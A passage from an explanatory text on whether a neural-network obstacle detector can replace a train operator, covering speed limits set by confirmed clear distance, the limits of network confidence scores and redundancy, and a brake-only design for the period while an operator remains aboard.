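For that, the detector would need to produce positive evidence that the track is clear, for example by identifying both rails and the space above them as unobstructed up to a certain distance. The train could then limit its speed to what that distance allows, as it does under restricted speed, but with the detector doing the operator's job of looking ahead. With a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and two seconds for processing and brake build-up, 300 metres of confirmed clear track would permit about 69 km/h. If fog cut the distance to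 100 metres, the limit would fall to 38 km/h.

The output "clear" could still be wrong. Engineers can analyse every way a relay might fail, but they cannot do this for a network with millions of learned numbers. A high confidence score does not prove that the output is right, because a network can give a high score to a wrong answer about an unfamiliar object. A second network trained on the same images may well make the same mistake. A laser scanner that measures the shape of the space ahead would give evidence that is more independent, although heavy fog could impair both it and the camera.

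While an operator is still aboard, a railway can avoid much of the problem by letting the detector apply the brakes but never release them or extend the train's movement authority. If the detector misses an obstacle, the train is then no less safe than it would be without the detector, provided the operator keeps looking. Once the railway replaces the operator with the detector, no operator is watching the track, and the train runs at full speed partly because the detector has found nothing. The railway therefore has to show that it is safe to treat "nothing detected" as permission to move.
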